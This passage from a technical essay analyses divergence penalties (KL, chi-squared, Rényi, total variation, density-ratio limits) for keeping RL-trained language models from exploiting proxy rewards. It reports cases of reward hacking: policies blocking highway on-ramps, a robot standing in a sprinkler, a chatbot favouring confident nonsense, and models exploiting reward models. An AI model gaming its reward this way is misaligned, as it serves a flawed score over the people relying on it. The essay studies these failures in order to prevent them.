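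Let ρ be the density ratio, the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference's. Where KL divergence averages ln ρ over the policy's outputs, the chi-squared divergence averages ρ itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho]-1.$$

Suppose a response has become a million times more likely and now makes up 1% of the policy's outputs. It contributes 0.14 nats to the KL divergence and 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

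### A guarantee for correlated rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues, who call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with true reward under a base policy, use the chi-squared divergence to guarantee an improvement in true reward. Let r be the correlation, and let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of the proxy and true rewards under the reference. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, for any policy that never does what the reference never does,

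$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[V]}{\sigma_V}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[U]}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof expresses both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the reference, the remainder has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any further rise in the proxy must come from true reward.

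In the toy model of answer length, where extra length first helps and then does harm, the proxy and true utility have a correlation of 0.96. As the KL penalty weakens, the gain in true utility guaranteed by the theorem rises to 0.79 points at about 0.9 nats, then falls to zero at about 2 nats. The actual gain at 0.9 nats is 0.99, and the best possible gain is 1.25, at 3.1 nats. A developer who maximized the guaranteed gain would give up some improvement but stop well before the harm begins.

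To calculate the guarantee, developers need to know r, which they could estimate by having people carefully rate a sample of the reference's responses. But such a sample would probably miss rare disasters. If one response in a billion did a million points of damage, it would add 1,000 to the variance of V. In the toy model, this would cut the correlation from 0.96 to about 0.03. A sample of 10,000 responses would have only a one-in-100,000 chance of including that response.

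The guarantee may also be too conservative to allow any progress. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain. Maximizing the right-hand side still prevents reward hacking, which they define as optimizing the proxy and ending with less true reward than the base policy. Copying the base policy makes the right-hand side zero, so its maximum can't be negative.

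### Actions and the situations they lead to

The divergence in Theorem 5.1 compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it reaches and actions it takes over time, usually with later steps given less weight. The usual KL penalty instead compares two policies' action distributions, or how likely each policy is to take each action in the same situation.

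Small differences in actions can add up to large differences in outcomes. In a diabetes treatment simulator, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Theorem A.5 in the same paper shows more generally that, for almost any penalty on the average divergence between action distributions, there is a case where a policy improves the penalized objective but lowers true reward. The construction uses a small chance of leaving a good state for a bad one. If a policy raises that chance from 1% to 2% per step, its action distribution diverges from the base policy's by only 0.004 nats per step, but it reaches the bad state twice as fast. The KL penalty is so small because it is averaged over time. Summed over the whole run,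 the divergence would not vanish, which supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to consider the total.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of comparison agree, since the prompt is the only situation and the response is the only action. The KL versions agree even if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two kinds of comparison can differ once a model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns. Switching to occupancy measures isn't enough by itself, because KL between occupancy measures has the same weakness with heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues point out.

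### What Laidlaw and colleagues measured

The experiments used policies trained in five environments. In the traffic simulator, a policy rewarded for average speed and trained without regularization learned to block highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy reward left out the political consequences of lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot could raise its proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes appear watered. For the chatbot, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy.

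The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no regularization | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
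| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Applying the penalty to occupancy measures instead of actions made a large difference for glucose, where penalties on actions gave no improvement over the base policy. Replacing KL with chi-squared made a large difference only in the grid world. When the penalty compared states alone, KL had a better median than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic simulators, although its traffic results varied enormously between runs.

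For the chatbot, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13 points, less than the 0.27-point standard deviation of the KL runs. This is weak evidence that chi-squared gives better chatbots, though its results were steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The experimenters didn't train a chatbot on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimization could exploit that model too.

Each figure uses the best penalty strength for that method, which would be hard for a developer to find without observing true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more in practice than the small differences between the best results. But occupancy penalties are harder to compute. Their method, ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization), trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behavior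 and uses its output to estimate the density ratio.

### How the best policy changes

Rényi divergence generalizes both KL and chi-squared. For an order α above 1, it is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\rho^{\,\alpha-1}\big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. It never decreases as α rises, so a given numerical limit is at least as strict at a higher order.

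Zhang and colleagues derive the policy with the highest proxy reward under a limit on Rényi divergence. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring responses, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(U(x,y)-t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The threshold t depends on the limit, and the plus sign means that responses scoring below t get zero probability. At order 2, the density ratio of a response scoring above t is proportional to how far its reward exceeds t, whereas under a KL penalty the ratio grows exponentially with the reward. Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed this form of training as chi-squared preference optimization in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). According to Laidlaw and colleagues, that work is mainly theoretical and trains on preference data with a method similar to direct preference optimization, which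 needs no separate reward model.

The earlier example with three responses shows the effect. Both trained policies in the next table have an average proxy reward of 2.36, up from 1.33 under the reference.

| | Reference | KL optimum | Chi-squared optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correct answer | 70% | 36% | 0% |
| Thorough correct answer | 29% | 39% | 88% |
| Confident nonsense | 1% | 24% | 12% |
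| Average true utility | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.76 |

Chi-squared training gets more of its reward from the thorough answer, so it needs less of the nonsense to reach the same score. It also eliminates the plain answer, which would be a loss if some users preferred it. If the limit keeps loosening, the threshold eventually reaches 2, the thorough answer's score, and the model produces only the nonsense.

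### Heavy-tailed rewards

Unlike a KL limit, a limit on chi-squared divergence prevents catastrophic Goodhart if the reward has finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain in average reward is at most the reward's standard deviation under the base model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. In the earlier Pareto example, where the chance of exceeding t is t^-3, three of the policies gained 15 points, which requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. As the threshold rose from 1,000 to 10 million, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 nats to 0.000034, while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 100,000 to a billion.

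The same inequality limits how far average true utility can fall, which a KL limit doesn't do when the harm is heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, responses that do a million points of damage have a probability of 10^-15 under the reference, so they contribute a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points to true utility. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, they could therefore lower the average by at most about 0.03 points, whereas at a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats they could lower it by 100 points.

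If the reward's variance under the base model is infinite, a limit on chi-squared divergence fails as a KL limit does. Suppose the chance that the reward exceeds t is t^-1.5. A policy could raise the share of rewards above 10^10 from 10^-15 to 10^-9, gaining about 30 points at a chi-squared divergence of 0.001. With a higher threshold, a policy could achieve the same gain at a smaller chi-squared divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 4 is 6.9 for the first policy and increases as the threshold rises.

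These cases follow from Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz. A limit on Rényi divergence of order α limits the average reward if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). Order 2 requires a finite variance, higher orders require weaker conditions, and a limit on the largest density ratio requires only a finite average. Weibull-type rewards, whose tails fall like exp(−x^θ), have finite moments of every order, so a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is enough.

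Zhang and colleagues give a more specific bound for such rewards in Theorem 5.2:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[U]\;\le\;C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\,[D_\alpha+c\,]^{1/\theta}+2\Big).$$

C measures the reward's spread, and c depends on α and θ. The allowed gain grows as a power of the Rényi divergence, whereas the Cauchy–Schwarz limit grows exponentially with it. But the bound is loose for small changes. With α = 2 and θ = 1/2, it allows a gain of at least 8.9C at zero divergence, where the actual gain is zero. The bound also limits only the proxy reward, so true utility could fall while the proxy stays within it.

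Their Theorem 5.3 concerns best-of-n sampling. Its Rényi divergence is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{n^{\alpha}}{\alpha(n-1)+1},$$

which never exceeds ln n. For n = 1,000 and order 2 this is 6.2, only slightly above the KL bound of 5.9. The gain in proxy reward grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n sampling avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This again concerns only the proxy's growth, not true utility.

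### Tests with inflated rewards

Since ordinary reward-model scores looked roughly light-tailed, Zhang and colleagues made them heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to a power κ of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This keeps the ranking of responses the same but exaggerates extreme scores. At κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps and, every 10 steps, used a stronger reward model to score its responses to 128 held-out prompts.

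As the policy moved away from the reference, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Adding Weibull noise to the rewards instead of raising them to a power led to the same pattern.

They also tested Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 in the token-level attack on a Skywork reward model. A separate reward model served as judge. Its scores had risen and then fallen under KL, but with either Rényi penalty they tended to rise along with the attacked model's scores and then level off. The attacked model's scores also had a less extreme upper tail, especially at order 4.

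All these runs used a penalty strength of 1. Rényi divergence rises with its order, so the same strength penalizes a given change more at higher orders. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stronger regularization, and a larger KL coefficient might have achieved part of it. The judges were also reward models, not people. In the attack, the judge scored decoded answers without the prompts, so a steady score is weak evidence that the answers were good.

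### Limits on the density ratio

The most direct way to keep rare behavior rare is to limit how much more likely any response can become. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed a simple way to do this. A quantilizer ranks the reference's responses by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked responses that make up a fraction f of the reference's probability, and samples from them in their original proportions.

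Every response's probability is then multiplied by at most 1/f. Let h(y) be the harm a response does, with zero as the minimum. The expected harm is at most

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,h(y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{f}\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,h(y).$$

This holds for any proxy, however wrong, and for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. With f = 1%, expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold, and a one-in-a-million behavior can reach a probability of at most one in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow the same behavior to reach a probability of 38%.

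The Rényi optimum becomes a quantilizer as α goes to infinity, because the exponent 1/(α − 1) goes to zero and every response above the threshold gets the same density ratio. No policy with density ratios of at most 1/f has a higher average proxy reward than the quantilizer.

Developers can get the same protection by drawing n responses from the reference model and returning one at random from the k with the highest scores. No response then becomes more than n/k times as likely as it was under the reference model. With 1,000 responses, best-of-n sampling (k = 1) has a limit of 1,000, and choosing at random from the top ten lowers it to 100.

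The limit must apply to the whole response or task, because an agent that quantilizes each of ten successive decisions with f = 10% could make some sequences ten billion times more likely. But a limit on whole texts is very strict for trained policies. If each of a response's 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the response would become about 21,000 times more likely. A density-ratio limit of 100 would forbid this harmless drift, even though the drift could add less than 10 nats to the KL divergence.

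### Total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, only reward-optimal actions become more likely. This is because total variation distance ignores how unlikely a response was to begin with. Moving 10% of the probability from one response to another changes the distance by at most 0.1, whether the second response was common or extremely rare. The optimal policy therefore moves as much probability as the limit allows to the response with the highest proxy reward.

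A score slightly above all the others raises a behavior's probability as much as a score of 1,000,000 does, so even a small scoring error can make a rare behavior common.

### Bounded rewards

Developers can keep the KL penalty and limit the reward instead. If every score lies within a range of R points, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain in average reward to R times the square root of KL/2. With a range of 10 points, a policy at 0.0024 nats can gain at most 0.35 points, so catastrophic Goodhart can't occur.

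A bounded reward also limits density ratios at the optimum of KL-penalized training. If the reward has range R and the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal policy makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the base model does. As with verifiers, this gives little protection when the penalty is weak.

Clipping does not correct reward errors inside the permitted range. Models exploit such errors even when rewards are only pass or fail. Clipping also gives the same reward to an excellent answer and a hack if both score above the limit, so the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model does.

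Bounding rewards causes a more serious problem when extreme outcomes are real, as they are for the stock-trading agent that Kwa and colleagues describe. Suppose one of its strategies earns $100 on 99.9% of days and loses $1 million on the rest. The strategy loses an average of about $900 a day. If developers clip each day's result at $1,000 in either direction, the average becomes a profit of about $99, and the agent learns to take the risk.

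Clipping only the gains would avoid this mistake, because real losses would count in full. It would still prevent catastrophic Goodhart, which depends on the upper tail, since an accounting error could no longer add an enormous reward. However, the agent would still undervalue rare large profits, and it could still gain by hiding a large loss.

### One rare behavior under each constraint

To make the comparison fair, each limit in the next table is just loose enough to let training raise a useful behavior from 10% of responses to 50%. The last column gives the highest probability that each limit would then allow for a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model.

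| Constraint | Limit | Highest probability of the rare behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.40 | 40% |
| KL divergence | 0.51 nats | 5.2% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.78 | 0.13% |
| Rényi divergence, order 4 | 1.38 nats | 0.009% |
| KL penalty with a bounded reward, at the optimum | range of 2.2β | 0.0009% |
| Density ratio | 5 | 0.0005% |

Sorting responses into two groups, as in the KL bound, gives the other divergence figures too. For chi-squared, the two-group inequality is

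$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{p(1-p)}\;\le\;\chi^2,$$

so the highest q is close to the square root of χ²·p. A behavior's rarity now enters through a square root instead of a logarithm, and making it a hundred times rarer under the reference cuts its highest probability by a factor of ten.

The advantage of a chi-squared limit over a KL budget shrinks when policies move as far from the base model as they often do in practice. Because Rényi divergence rises with its order, a policy at 6 nats of KL has a chi-squared divergence of at least 402. A chi-squared limit loose enough to allow that policy would let the rare behavior reach at least 2%. This is much lower than the 48% a 6-nat KL budget allows, but still far too high for a dangerous behavior. Developers would need to use a stricter measure and also accept smaller changes to the model.

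### Harm that is already common

Stricter measures help most against behavior the reference rarely shows. A KL budget of 9.2 nats lets a policy always imitate a persona that writes one in 10,000 of the reference's responses. A density-ratio limit of 100 would keep that persona to 1% of the policy's responses. Stricter measures could also limit how much a policy amplifies an imitator's mistakes. Developers could instead measure density ratios from the pessimistic imitator, which would be at least as strict as measuring them from the demonstrators.

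Gradient regularization steers training away from places where the proxy gives similar responses very different scores, and doesn't measure closeness to a reference. Ackermann and colleagues reason that if true reward changes gradually between similar responses, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of the responses in such a pair. The method can avoid some errors, but it doesn't target harm that the proxy consistently fails to penalize.

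A perfect copy of the base policy satisfies every limit in the table, just as it satisfies a KL limit. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy with a positive guaranteed gain is near-optimal if the base policy was, but their result gives no such assurance when the base policy is poor.

The choice of measure makes much less difference to how much an already common harm could increase. Under the same limits, a reward that favored dangerous medical advice could raise its share of answers from 5% to 38% with KL, 34% with chi-squared, 30% with Rényi divergence of order 4 and 25% with the density ratio.
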